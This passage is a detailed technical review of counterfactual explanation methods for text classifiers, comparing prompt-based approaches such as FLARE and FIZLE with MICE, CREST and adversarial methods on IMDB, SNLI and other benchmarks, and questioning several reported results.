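One SNLI pair in the first version has the premise "A man reads the paper in a bar with green lighting" and the hypothesis "The man is climbing a mountain". The classifier labels the pair a contradiction.

In the first prompt, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tell the model that it is "an oracle explanation module in a machine learning pipeline". They give it the task, the text and the label, add that the classifier predicted the label correctly, and ask for the latent features that caused the prediction, by which they mean general properties of the text such as tone or ambiguity. In another contradictory pair, a family feels ocean waves at their feet in the premise and is out at a restaurant in the hypothesis. For this pair, GPT-4 answered "Location discrepancy, activity mismatch, context inconsistency", and a very similar list would fit the pair about the man in the bar.

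The second prompt requests the words in the text that go with those features. For the man in the bar, a sensible answer would include "bar", "climbing" and "mountain".

In the third prompt, the model has to change the label by editing only a minimal set of the words it has just listed. The meaning of the text may change, but the result has to make sense and be plausible. GPT-4 changed the hypothesis to "The man is ordering a drink", and the classifier's label went from contradiction to neutral.

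Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried two shorter variants. One skips the latent features and starts with the list of words, and the other asks for the edit in a single prompt. GPT-4 wrote "The man is reading a paper" with the first variant and "The man is reading a newspaper" with the second. The classifier labelled both entailment.

They credit the full pipeline's edit with adding new and plausible information, since people order drinks in bars. That is a doubtful advantage in an explanation, because all three edits replace two words and show only that the classifier stops predicting "contradiction" once the mountain is removed.

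Only the single prompt specifies the target label, which also affects the results. In the full pipeline, the model just has to change the label, so it can choose between the two remaining labels on SNLI and among the three remaining on AG News, a set of short news articles on four topics.

### What the method learns about the classifier

The classifiers in these experiments are versions of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned separately for each dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues run the classifier on the test texts, discard the ones it gets wrong, and put its label for each remaining text into the first prompt. They run it again only after the edit is finished, to see whether the label has changed. MICE, by comparison, uses the classifier's gradients and may run it on hundreds of candidate edits for one text.

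Even that single label tells the language model nothing about this particular classifier. Write $y^*(x)$ for the true label of a text and $G$ for the language model with its prompts. The edit depends on the text and the predicted label, and for every text that Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep, the predicted label is the true one:

$$x'=G\big(x,f(x)\big)=G\big(x,y^*(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the classifier $f$, so any two classifiers that label a text correctly lead to the same prompt. Any difference between the resulting edits is due to chance.

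Both toy classifiers from the first section, the one that relies mostly on the rating and the one that ignores it, correctly label "Bad film, 3/10" negative. FLARE would send the same prompt for both, and the language model might well return "Great film, 8/10", which would flip both labels.

The latent features are therefore the language model's guess, based on what it learned in training, at why a text like this would have this label. In the revised version, Bhattacharjee and colleagues say GPT-4's lists are high quality and informative about the classifier's reasons, but they don't test the lists against the classifier. Two of their four examples are entailment pairs, one about an old man posing in front of an advertisement and one about teenage girls talking next to lockers. GPT-4 listed consistency of subject, action and object for both. These features describe entailment in general,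 so they would fit any classifier that labelled the pairs correctly.

A method with so little information can still flip most labels, because an accurate classifier usually notices when the true label changes. Let $t$ be the share of edits that change the true label, and let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on those edits. The classifier labelled the original correctly. If the true label is now different and the classifier is right again, its label must have changed. So

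$$\text{FR}\ \geq\ t\times a$$

If a language model changes the true label in 95% of texts and the classifier labels 93% of those edited texts correctly, the flip rate is at least 88%. This holds for any classifier with that accuracy, whatever it relies on. A high flip rate for FLARE therefore mainly shows that the classifier is good at its task and that the language model can rewrite a text to suit a different label.

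A follow-up paper, *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), reports that its DistilBERT classifiers were 93.4% accurate on ordinary test texts from IMDB, 94.6% on AG News and 86.3% on SNLI. Accuracy on edited texts can be higher or lower. A model told to make a review negative will rarely write an ambivalent one, so edited reviews may be easier to classify than real ones. But the network that Kaushik and colleagues trained did much worse on rewritten reviews than on ordinary ones.

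Prompted edits do not always change the true label either. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran FLARE with five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had people label 45 of each model's edits per dataset. People gave a new label to all of the SNLI edits, 71% to 87% of the AG News edits, and 51% to 73% of the edits to SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

Edits that don't change the true label can still be revealing, as when MICE changed "7/10" to "4/10". FLARE could make the same edit, but only if the language model happened to generate it.

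Like AutoCAD, FLARE leaves out misclassified texts, the only ones whose label would give information about the particular classifier. Its first prompt states that the prediction was correct, so it would need different wording for these texts.

### Two versions of the results

In the first version, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested all three variants on five language models. GPT-4 was the strongest of them.

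| GPT-4, first version | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: distance | AG News: flip rate | AG News: distance | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 96.8% | 0.161 | 86.8% | 0.263 | 69.6% | 0.191 |
| Words only | 97.2% | 0.142 | 82.4% | 0.232 | 73.6% | 0.153 |
| Single prompt | 99.6% | 0.226 | 84.4% | 0.278 | 78.0% | 0.152 |

With GPT-4, the single prompt flipped more labels than the full pipeline on IMDB and SNLI, and slightly fewer on AG News. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 understands the task well enough not to need the extra steps.

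Across five models and three datasets, the full pipeline had a higher flip rate than the single prompt in seven of the fifteen comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline has benefits "in most cases", which is hard to reconcile with that count.

The comparison is also uneven, because the single prompt names a target label and the full pipeline doesn't. This may be why the single prompt did better with four of the five models on SNLI. In the revised version, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that having several labels to choose from may have confused the weaker models on AG News. IMDB gives a fairer test of the extra steps because it has only two labels, so the target is clear even when the prompt doesn't name it. On IMDB, the extra steps raised the flip rate from 59.2% to 85.6% with GPT-3.5, from 64.7% to 84.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama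 2, and from 66.7% to 91.7% with the 13-billion version. The rate fell slightly with GPT-4 and with text-davinci-003, an instruction-following version of GPT-3.

The steps can keep a model from writing a counterfactual in the everyday sense, a remark about what might have happened, instead of editing the pair it was given. When the smaller Llama 2 model received the single prompt with a pair about four adults eating on a tile floor, it wrote that if they had eaten standing on a carpet, they would have been more comfortable and less likely to get hungry again soon. With the full pipeline, the same model produced a usable edit.

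The distances in the table are Levenshtein distances divided by the length of the longer text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define them by character, so they can't be compared with the word-based figures for MICE. In the table, as for most of the other models, the words-only variant generally made the smallest edits. It did so in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the latent features usually made the edits larger, which suggests that the list of words is the step that keeps them small, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues credit the full pipeline with the smallest edits.

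In the revised version, they tested only the three OpenAI models, on 250 texts from each dataset, and lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.4 to 0.2. The full pipeline with GPT-4 scored 98.0% on IMDB, 84.8% on AG News and 70.4% on SNLI, much as before. The comparison between variants shrank to IMDB and the two weaker models:

| IMDB flip rate | Full pipeline | Words only | Single prompt |
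|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, first version | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| text-davinci-003, revised version | 97.2% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5, first version | 85.6% | 78.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5, revised version | 86.4% | 78.5% | 59.2% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from the revised rows that the latent features help. But the figures for the two shorter variants are identical in both versions to the second decimal place, so the team apparently reran only the full pipeline. For text-davinci-003, the rerun alone moved the full pipeline from last place to first, and its lead over the single prompt is about five reviews out of 250. The full pipeline's advantage with GPT-3.5 is much too large to be an accident of the rerun.

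The revised version leaves out the GPT-4 comparison and the comparisons on AG News and SNLI, where the single prompt had often done better. Together, the two versions support the narrower claim that breaking the task into steps helped weaker models edit film reviews, but they offer little evidence that it helped GPT-4.

Larger edits may account for some of the revised scores. Between the first version and the revision, the full pipeline's distance on IMDB rose from 0.161 to 0.415 with GPT-4 and from 0.153 to 0.440 with GPT-3.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no reason for the increase. They also don't report distances for the revised comparison between variants, so it is unclear how much of the full pipeline's success came from rewriting more of the text.

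Neither version contains a measure of fluency. The evidence for the quality of FLARE's writing is a handful of printed examples.

### FIZLE: the same idea without latent features

The 2024 follow-up presents a simpler method called FIZLE. In its guided variant, the model first lists the words that caused the label, then edits a minimal set of them. The naive variant uses a single prompt. Both variants specify the target label, and neither uses latent features or examples. FIZLE has the same information limit as FLARE because its prompts also contain one correctly predicted label per text.

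Many of the FIZLE results were first reported under FLARE. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and both Llama 2 models exactly match those of FLARE's two shorter variants, so they don't count as a second experiment. It is also unclear which prompt produced the guided results, because FIZLE's guided prompt names a target label and FLARE's words-only prompt did not.

Three models were new, and for these Bhattacharjee and colleagues report:

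| Model and variant | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: distance | AG News: flip rate | AG News: distance | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, guided | 93.6% | 0.389 | 62.5% | 0.192 | 66.6% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o, naive | 99.6% | 0.560 | 90.1% | 0.549 | 79.4% | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guided | 98.6% | 0.413 | 66.3% | 0.173 | 47.1% | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o-mini, naive | 100.0% | 0.642 | 66.6% | 0.485 | 51.4% | 0.282 |
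| Llama 3 8B, guided | 91.0% | 0.453 | 47.5% | 0.197 | 44.9% | 0.216 |
| Llama 3 8B, naive | 97.3% | 0.522 | 75.4% | 0.505 | 61.6% | 0.466 |

In all nine pairs, the naive prompt flipped more labels and the guided prompt made smaller edits. Because both prompts name the target, this is a cleaner comparison than the one in the first FLARE paper. A list of words keeps the edit small, sometimes too small to flip the label. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on IMDB came with a distance of 0.642, which is closer to writing a new review than to editing the old one. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found the same trade-off when models explaining their own classifications had to name their reasons before editing.

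In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran FIZLE with Llama 3 8B on AG News and found that for 64.5% of the articles, the model listed some words that did not occur in the article. They replaced the model's list with words that an attribution method had drawn from a fine-tuned classifier. They also cite Delaunay and colleagues (2024), who objected that FLARE's latent features make the method more complex without significantly improving it. The GPT-4 results in the first version support this criticism.

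### CORE and DISCO: prompting for training data

Before FLARE, researchers had prompted language models to write counterfactuals for training data rather than for explanations. Two methods from 2022 used GPT-3, and both added more components around the model than FLARE does.

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) designed *CORE* to produce more varied edits than people or earlier programs tend to write. They trained a retriever to find sentences that mean the opposite of a given text, using human edits as good matches and paraphrases of the original as bad ones. For film reviews, the retriever searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews. GPT-3 is then prompted to use helpful words from the retrieved sentences, and the prompt also includes the instructions given to Kaushik's crowd workers and four worked examples. One negative review included the phrase "this lamentable 5 minutes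 of Arnie on the screen". The retriever found a sentence that called something else a spectacular production, and GPT-3 changed the phrase to "this spectacular 5 minutes".

The variety made the edits less similar to the original texts. On IMDB, the average edit distance was 0.506, against 0.195 for MICE and 0.156 for human edits. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 41% of the IMDB edits did not have the intended label. Adding them to the training data still raised a classifier's accuracy on SST2 from 84.6% to 90.8%. That error rate is tolerable in training, which averages over thousands of examples, but a user who wants one decision explained sees only one edit, and it may not have the intended label.

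Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, worked on sentence pairs. A parser divides the premise into phrases, and GPT-3 fills in each phrase in turn to suit a named target label. Most of these attempts fail, since nobody knows beforehand which phrase matters, so a separate classifier acts as a filter. If $P$ is the premise, $P'$ the edited premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $y'$ the target, the filter keeps edits with a large value of

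$$\Delta=p(y'\mid P',H)-p(y'\mid P,H)$$

which is the increase in the probability of the target label.

Crowd workers judged that 83.1% of the filtered edits in a sample had the target label, compared with 82.6% of human-written edits. GPT-3 did worse than people at writing contradictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it tended to produce neutral pairs by adding unrelated content, whereas people often inserted a negation.

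DISCO's filter is a strong model chosen for its accuracy, so which edits survive depends on that model's predictions. Replacing the filter with the classifier under study would give a method close to MICE with a prompted generator.

### What newer models have changed

Prompting a model only once is still unreliable with newer models, at least with the open ones that researchers have tried. In the *iFlip* experiments, Wang and colleagues ran FIZLE's naive prompt with three such models against a BERT classifier, editing the premise and the hypothesis of SNLI pairs separately.

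| Flip rate | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.4% | 16.4% | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |

All of these scores are lower than those GPT-4 reached with a single prompt in 2023. The gap is small for the largest model on film reviews but wide on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues raised most of the scores considerably by giving the model feedback and having it try again.

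The set-up may matter as much as the model. Llama 3 8B flipped 75.4% of AG News labels with the naive prompt in the FIZLE paper, while Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model about nine times as large, flipped 41.6% here. The classifiers and test samples were different, so we can't tell from these numbers which model is better at the task. Given these results, though, it is risky to attribute any gain or loss between papers to the use of a newer model.

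Larger models don't always flip more labels either. In the FitCF experiments, Wang and colleagues had each model both write the edits and classify them. On AG News, FIZLE flipped 93.5% of labels with Llama 3 8B, 49.0% with Qwen2.5 32B and 21.5% with Qwen2.5 72B. The largest model changed far less of the text than the other two, so it may have more strictly followed the instruction to make minimal changes. On SST2, where one adjective can decide the label, flip rates ranged only from 86.8% to 95.5%.

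GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the strongest proprietary model in any of these experiments. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and might do much better with the same prompt. But they would still receive only the text and the label, so they would have no more information about the classifier than GPT-4 did.

The evidence on text quality is more favourable. In the FitCF experiments, the original AG News articles had an average perplexity of 95.7, while the FIZLE edits averaged 53.1 and 84.1 with the two Qwen models and 123.7 with Llama 3 8B. On SST2, the originals averaged 309.5 and the edits between 167.5 and 257.9. The edits therefore had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the human-written originals in five of six cases, whereas MMiCE's edits had higher perplexity than the originals. Some of the reduction probably comes from rewriting in a more predictable style. Qwen2.5 32B,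 whose edits had the lowest perplexity on AG News, made more word changes than the original articles had words.

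## Benchmark comparisons of MICE, FLARE and their rivals

Ross and colleagues compared MICE only with versions of itself. *LLMs as Counterfactual Explanation Modules* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the FLARE paper, compared FLARE only with its own shorter variants. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly because the papers used different texts, classifiers and units of distance.

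*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) is a benchmark that tests every method on the same texts and the same two classifiers, both versions of the language model BERT. The IMDB classifier is 89% accurate and the SNLI classifier 90%. The film reviews are the 488 that Kaushik's crowd workers had already edited, so the human edits can be tested in the same way.

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues added FLARE and some simple prompts to the comparison. They apparently copied the scores for MICE and CREST from the 2024 paper, since all but two of the figures that appear in both papers match.

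### Film reviews

The simple prompts are one-shot prompts that give the language model an instruction, the target label and one worked example. The model writes the edit in a single attempt. In the review prompt that Nguyen and colleagues print, the worked example changes "Long, boring, blasphemous" to "Long, fascinating, soulful". GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesion and fluency from 1 to 5.

| IMDB | Flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Grammar | Cohesion | Fluency |
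|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62 | 2.71 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| FLARE | 0.89 | 39.4 | 46 | 3.06 | 3.14 | 3.07 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 45 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.33 |
| One-shot, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 46.2 | 46 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.16 |
| One-shot, GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 47.5 | 45 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| One-shot, Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 81.9 | 59 | 3.21 | 3.15 | 2.70 |

(CREST's cohesion mark comes from the 2024 paper. The 2025 paper has 1.27, which looks like a typing error, because only 2.27 fits the average that the 2024 paper gives for CREST's three marks.)

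MICE flipped the label on every review, while FLARE failed to flip about one in nine. FLARE's text scored better on all four quality measures, including by about a third of a point on each of GPT-3.5's ratings. The two methods changed almost the same number of tokens, so smaller edits can't explain FLARE's better text quality.

Part of the explanation is probably that MICE leaves more of the original opinion in place. The 2024 paper includes a short negative review that every method flipped. MICE, CREST, Llama 2 and the human editors replaced words like "terrible" and "trash" with positive ones. Llama 2 and the human editors also changed "screwed up", but MICE and CREST left it in, so their versions contain both praise and criticism of the film.

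That inconsistency lowers the text quality but is useful in an explanation. MICE's version shows that the classifier switches to "positive" even with "screwed up" still in the review, which the smoother versions don't show. The same was true of the toy classifier in the first section, where "Bad film, 8/10" was the more informative edit even though "Great film, 8/10" was the better sentence.

CREST scored badly on nearly every measure, but the benchmark put it at a disadvantage. MICE checks its candidates with the BERT classifier it is explaining. CREST checked its edits with its own T5 classifier, so its flip rate of 0.71 measures how often edits made for one classifier also work on another. CREST's perplexity of 45 is among the lowest in the table, although its grammar score is the worst. Bland or repetitive text is easy for GPT-2 to predict, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee good grammar.

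### Sentence pairs

On SNLI, the flip rates fell for every method, and FLARE lost its lead in text quality over MICE.

| SNLI | Flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Grammar | Cohesion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 0.85 | 5.6 | 100 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| FLARE | 0.20 | 2.2 | 61 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| CREST | 0.39 | 3.5 | 61 | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| One-shot, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 5.3 | 51 | 3.63 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
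| One-shot, GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 3.7 | 58 | 3.90 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| One-shot, Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 5.2 | 50 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 3.91 |

SNLI is harder because an edit has to change how two sentences relate, and most changes to either sentence leave the relation as it was. In the worked example from one of the SNLI prompts, the premise "Seven people are racing bikes on a sandy track" entails the hypothesis "The people are racing". It still does if "seven" becomes "nine", "sandy" becomes "muddy" or "bikes" becomes "horses". Changing "racing" to "riding" in the premise makes the pair neutral, since people riding bikes may or may not be racing. If the hypothesis were "The people are outdoors", the same edit would leave the relation unchanged.

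The label of a film review is much easier to change. Nearly any praise pushes the classifier towards "positive", and an edit that misses one complaint can make up for it elsewhere. Reviews also have no equivalent of the neutral label, which applies only when the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Treviso and colleagues left out neutral examples when they generated SNLI edits with CREST because the meaning of these examples is subtle.

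The classifier also contributes to the difficulty. Crowd workers' edits, which were meant to change the true label, flipped the classifier's predictions on 85% of IMDB examples but only 75% of SNLI examples.

On SNLI, MICE scores barely higher than FLARE for grammar, but it leads in cohesion by about as much as FLARE did on film reviews. MICE's perplexity is much worse, at 100 against FLARE's 61. The gap may be even larger, because the 2024 paper gives MICE's perplexity as 160. One of the two figures for MICE is presumably a misprint.

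High perplexity and decent grammar are compatible, because an unlikely word can be perfectly grammatical. In a short text, one or two such words have a large effect. If an edit makes one token $k$ times less probable in a text of $n$ tokens and leaves the other probabilities alone, it multiplies the perplexity by

$$k^{1/n}$$

If a 20-token sentence pair has a perplexity of 61, two replacements that are each 140 times less probable than the original words would raise it to 100. In a 230-token review with the same initial perplexity, they would raise it only to about 64. MICE ranks its candidates by the probability of the target label, so its ranking does not penalize an improbable word that makes that label more likely.

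On SNLI, the one-shot prompts still beat MICE on every measure of text quality. MICE's better scores in the comparison with FLARE therefore don't mean that fine-tuned editors write better sentence pairs than language models do.

### Why FLARE's SNLI edits look small

FLARE changed an average of 2.2 tokens per sentence pair, the smallest distance in the table, but it failed to flip the label on 80% of the pairs. An edit that doesn't flip the label isn't a counterfactual, so the small distance alone doesn't show that FLARE produces minimal counterfactuals.

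How misleading the average is depends on which edits it covers. The formula in the 2025 paper covers all of them, so an editor could reach an average of 2.2 by returning four pairs out of five unchanged and replacing 11 tokens in the fifth.

In the 2024 paper, Nguyen and colleagues report distances only for edits that flipped the label. If they did the same for FLARE, its distance of 2.2 covers only the one-fifth of pairs that it flipped, probably those where changing a word or two is enough. MICE's 5.6 covers 85% of the pairs, including many that FLARE couldn't flip. A fair comparison would use only the pairs that both methods flipped, but neither paper gives distances for those pairs alone.

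### Which language model ran FLARE

FLARE is only a series of prompts, so its results depend on the language model used. Nguyen and colleagues name the three models they used for their one-shot prompts but not the one they used for FLARE.

The developers' own results are consistent with the benchmark on IMDB but not on SNLI. With the full pipeline, Bhattacharjee and colleagues flipped between 84.0% and 96.8% of the IMDB labels, depending on the model, and the benchmark's 89% falls within that range. On SNLI, they flipped 69.6% with GPT-4, 46.0% and 40.5% with the two Llama 2 models, 42.2% with text-davinci-003 and 34.0% with GPT-3.5, all well above the benchmark's 20%.

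Their experiments differed from the benchmark in ways that could explain some of the gap. They used DistilBERT classifiers and discarded misclassified texts, which the benchmark may have kept. But the benchmark's SNLI classifier gets only about 10% of pairs wrong. Even if such pairs had been kept and FLARE had failed on all of them, GPT-3.5's 34% would have fallen only to about 31%.

The crowd workers' edits allow a rough estimate of how many of FLARE's edits changed the true label. The classifier gave a new label to 75% of the crowd workers' SNLI edits. Suppose it responds equally often when FLARE changes the true label, and let $t$ be the share of FLARE's edits that do so. Then

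$$0.20\ \geq\ 0.75\,t\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\ \leq\ 0.27$$

By this estimate, about three quarters of FLARE's edits left the relation between the sentences unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, who ran FLARE with five open models and found that people gave a new label to every SNLI edit in their sample. The benchmark run may have used a much weaker model, or there may have been errors in the prompts or in extracting the answers. Until someone repeats the run with a named model, the 20% figure is poor evidence about FLARE in general.

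### FLARE against a one-shot prompt

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a higher flip rate with a plain one-shot prompt than FLARE did on both datasets (0.93 against 0.89 on IMDB and 0.45 against 0.20 on SNLI). Its text quality scores were also slightly higher on IMDB and clearly higher on SNLI, though its edits were larger.

Nguyen and colleagues group FLARE with MICE and CREST as methods that require task-specific fine-tuning, which is wrong for FLARE. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used off-the-shelf language models, and Nguyen and colleagues' own summary of earlier work correctly describes FLARE as three prompting steps. The result therefore shows that the simpler of two prompting methods did better, not that prompting beats training.

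The simpler prompt may not be the reason, though. Llama 3.1 may be a better model than the one used for FLARE. The one-shot prompt also names the target label and includes a worked example, while FLARE's full pipeline does neither.

The lead on film reviews is also small, at about four points, or 20 reviews out of 488. One-shot Llama 2 flipped 70% of the IMDB labels in the 2024 paper and 78% in the 2025 paper. If a change of wording, model size or random draw can move a one-shot prompt's flip rate by eight points, a four-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. The 25-point lead on SNLI is too large to dismiss this way, but it depends on the doubtful FLARE run.

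### Edits as training data

Nguyen and colleagues also added the edits to the classifiers' training data and measured accuracy on new texts. On film reviews, neither MICE's nor FLARE's edits changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. On SNLI pairs that crowd workers had edited, accuracy rose from 50% to 55% with FLARE's edits, 61% with MICE's and 71% with human edits. These results don't measure how well an edit explains a classifier, because an edit can be a good explanation even if its new label is wrong. MICE's change from "7/10" to "4/10" was informative, but training on it would teach a new classifier that warm reviews can be negative. The human edits helped most on SNLI, although the people who wrote them had never consulted a classifier.

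### The 2024 results: adversarial attacks and human editors

The original CEval comparison included human editors and GBDA, an adversarial attack, but not FLARE. GBDA uses the classifier's gradients to learn which words at each position will flip the label, and it penalizes unnatural text and changes to the original meaning. "Quality" in the table is the average of the three marks from GPT-3.5.

| 2024 results | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: $\Delta P$ | IMDB: tokens changed | IMDB: quality | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: $\Delta P$ | SNLI: tokens changed | SNLI: quality |
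|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 1.00 | 0.91 | 38.5 | 2.77 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 5.64 | 3.33 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 46.1 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 4.85 | 2.16 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 0.70 | 70.5 | 2.27 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.53 | 2.72 |
| One-shot, Llama 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 73.9 | 3.14 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 6.15 | 3.63 |
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 0.84 | 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 0.80 | 29.3 | 2.96 | – | – | – | – |

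Nguyen and colleagues concluded that no method was best. MICE and GBDA, which can use the classifier, flipped the most labels, while Llama 2 and the human editors wrote the best text. GPT-3.5 rated Llama 2 above the human editors on both datasets, which is a reason to give small differences in its ratings little weight.

On SNLI, GBDA had a higher flip rate than MICE and made smaller edits, but its text was much worse. GBDA is an adversarial attack, which only has to change the classifier's prediction, so it also changes words unrelated to the label. In the short review with "screwed up", for example, it replaced the numbers "17 30".

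The $\Delta P$ column gives the average increase in the probability of the target label, the quantity DISCO uses as a filter. For most methods on IMDB, $\Delta P$ is almost the same as the flip rate, because the classifier nearly always gives one label a probability close to 1, both before and after the edit. MICE is the exception, with a flip rate of 1.00 and a $\Delta P$ of 0.91. It was the only method to produce a noticeable number of reviews that the classifier classified with low confidence.

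An editor that searches for small changes should produce this result. In the toy example, the minimal edit raised the score to +2, just past the threshold, while the edit with an unnecessary change raised it to +6. A high $\Delta P$ is desirable in an attack or a training example, but in an explanation it can mean that the editor changed more than necessary.

On SNLI, CREST and Llama 2 both flipped 39% of the labels, but CREST raised the probability of the target label ($\Delta P$) by only 0.10, against 0.33 for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a method with this pattern produces texts close to the classifier's decision boundary. Alternatively, many of CREST's edits may have changed the label to one other than the target, which counts as a flip but hardly raises the target's probability. If so, CREST's flip rate might be far below 39% under the stricter rule that Ross and colleagues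 use, which counts only changes to the target label.

### Attack, substitution and prompting on two other datasets

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tested close relatives of MICE and FLARE, but not MICE or FLARE themselves. They explained BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, SST-2 and QNLI. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. QNLI consists of questions, each paired with a sentence and labelled by whether the sentence contains the answer.

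HotFlip, the adversarial method, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the classifier's output, then searches for a few that together flip the label. CLOSS works similarly but takes its candidates from a masked language model, so they suit the context. It then estimates the value of each replacement by adding it to various sets of other replacements and averaging the effect. McAleese and Keane let both methods change at most 30% of the tokens. They also tested Polyjuice and ran both FIZLE prompts with GPT-4 Turbo.

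They report similarity, which the table converts to distance by subtracting it from 1.

| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: distance | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: distance | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.14 | 653 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.25 | 489 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.47 | 139 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.30 | 277 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 69 |
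| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.28 | 312 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 80 |

The prompted model again did well on film-review sentences and badly on sentence pairs, even though it was GPT-4 Turbo, which is much stronger than Llama 2. QNLI has only two labels, so SNLI's third label can't be the only reason sentence pairs are difficult.

One likely cause is that a sensible-looking edit often leaves the QNLI label unchanged. For example, if the question is when a war ended and the sentence is "The war ended in 1945", changing the year to 1950 makes the sentence false, but it still answers the question. To change the label, the edit has to remove the date or replace it with something irrelevant.

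McAleese and Keane instead suggest that on a dataset like QNLI, an editor can't always tell which words matter to the classifier without the classifier's gradients. CLOSS's results fit this explanation, because it flipped 99% of the labels while changing only 5% of the text. FIZLE's guided prompt, which has the model guess the important words, flipped even fewer labels than the naive one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had found the same on SNLI in the first FLARE paper. With all five models, the words-only variant flipped fewer labels than the single prompt, although only the single prompt named the target label.

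McAleese and Keane point out that a substitution method usually makes a text less natural with every word it replaces. On SST-2, however, the language models had better perplexity when they changed more of the text, because a model can rewrite text in its own predictable style. Polyjuice had the best perplexity on SST-2 but also changed the most text and flipped the fewest labels.

### Would stronger models close the gap?

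The newest language models in these comparisons date from 2024, so the flip rates are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do with the same prompts. In the 2025 comparison, replacing Llama 2 7B with GPT-4o-mini raised the one-shot flip rate from 0.78 to 0.94 on IMDB, but only from 0.41 to 0.50 on SNLI.

Other results suggest room for improvement on SNLI. With GPT-4 and a single prompt, Bhattacharjee and colleagues flipped 78% of the SNLI labels, about as many as the crowd workers did in CEval, though the classifier was different. Models can also exceed the crowd workers' rate, as GPT-4o-mini did on film reviews, perhaps because its edits were less ambiguous.

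The 2026 experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues, in which models explain their own classifications, don't help answer this question because they cover only tasks with two labels. Kalyvas and colleagues also acknowledge that scores for minimality and faithfulness may not show whether people find an explanation understandable or useful, and the same is true of all the scores in this section.

### One attempt against many

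Both research groups describe a trade-off in which methods with access to the classifier flip more labels and language models write better text. The two kinds of method also differ in whether they search. MICE, GBDA, HotFlip and CLOSS use the classifier's gradients to decide what to change and search through many possible edits, while FLARE, FIZLE and the one-shot prompts do neither.

Repeated attempts alone could make a large difference, as they did for MICE's weaker editors. If FLARE made ten independent attempts per SNLI pair, each with a 20% chance of success, and used the classifier to pick out a success, its flip rate would be about 0.89, higher than MICE's 0.85. The true gain would be smaller, since a model that fails on a pair once will probably fail on it again. These comparisons therefore can't show whether the prompted models failed because they lacked information about which words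 influenced the classifier or because they had only one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues tested these two factors separately in other experiments in the 2025 paper.

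## Experiments that give the prompted model information from the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues tested two ways of helping a prompted model. One gave the model a list of the words that matter most to the classifier, and the other let it make several attempts and had the classifier check them. They used the texts and classifiers from their earlier benchmark and added each kind of help to the one-shot prompt, first separately and then together. The extra attempts helped much more than the word list.

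### Important words and checked attempts

The method with the word list is called classifier-guided generation. Nguyen and colleagues rank the words of a text by gradient, as MICE does, and put the top 25% in the prompt. For a film review, that is a lot of words, and one of the prompts they print lists 50, including "mother", "time" and "plants". Under the instructions, the model "must change" these words but should also avoid unnecessary changes. MICE changed only 17% of the words in an average review, though for a different classifier.

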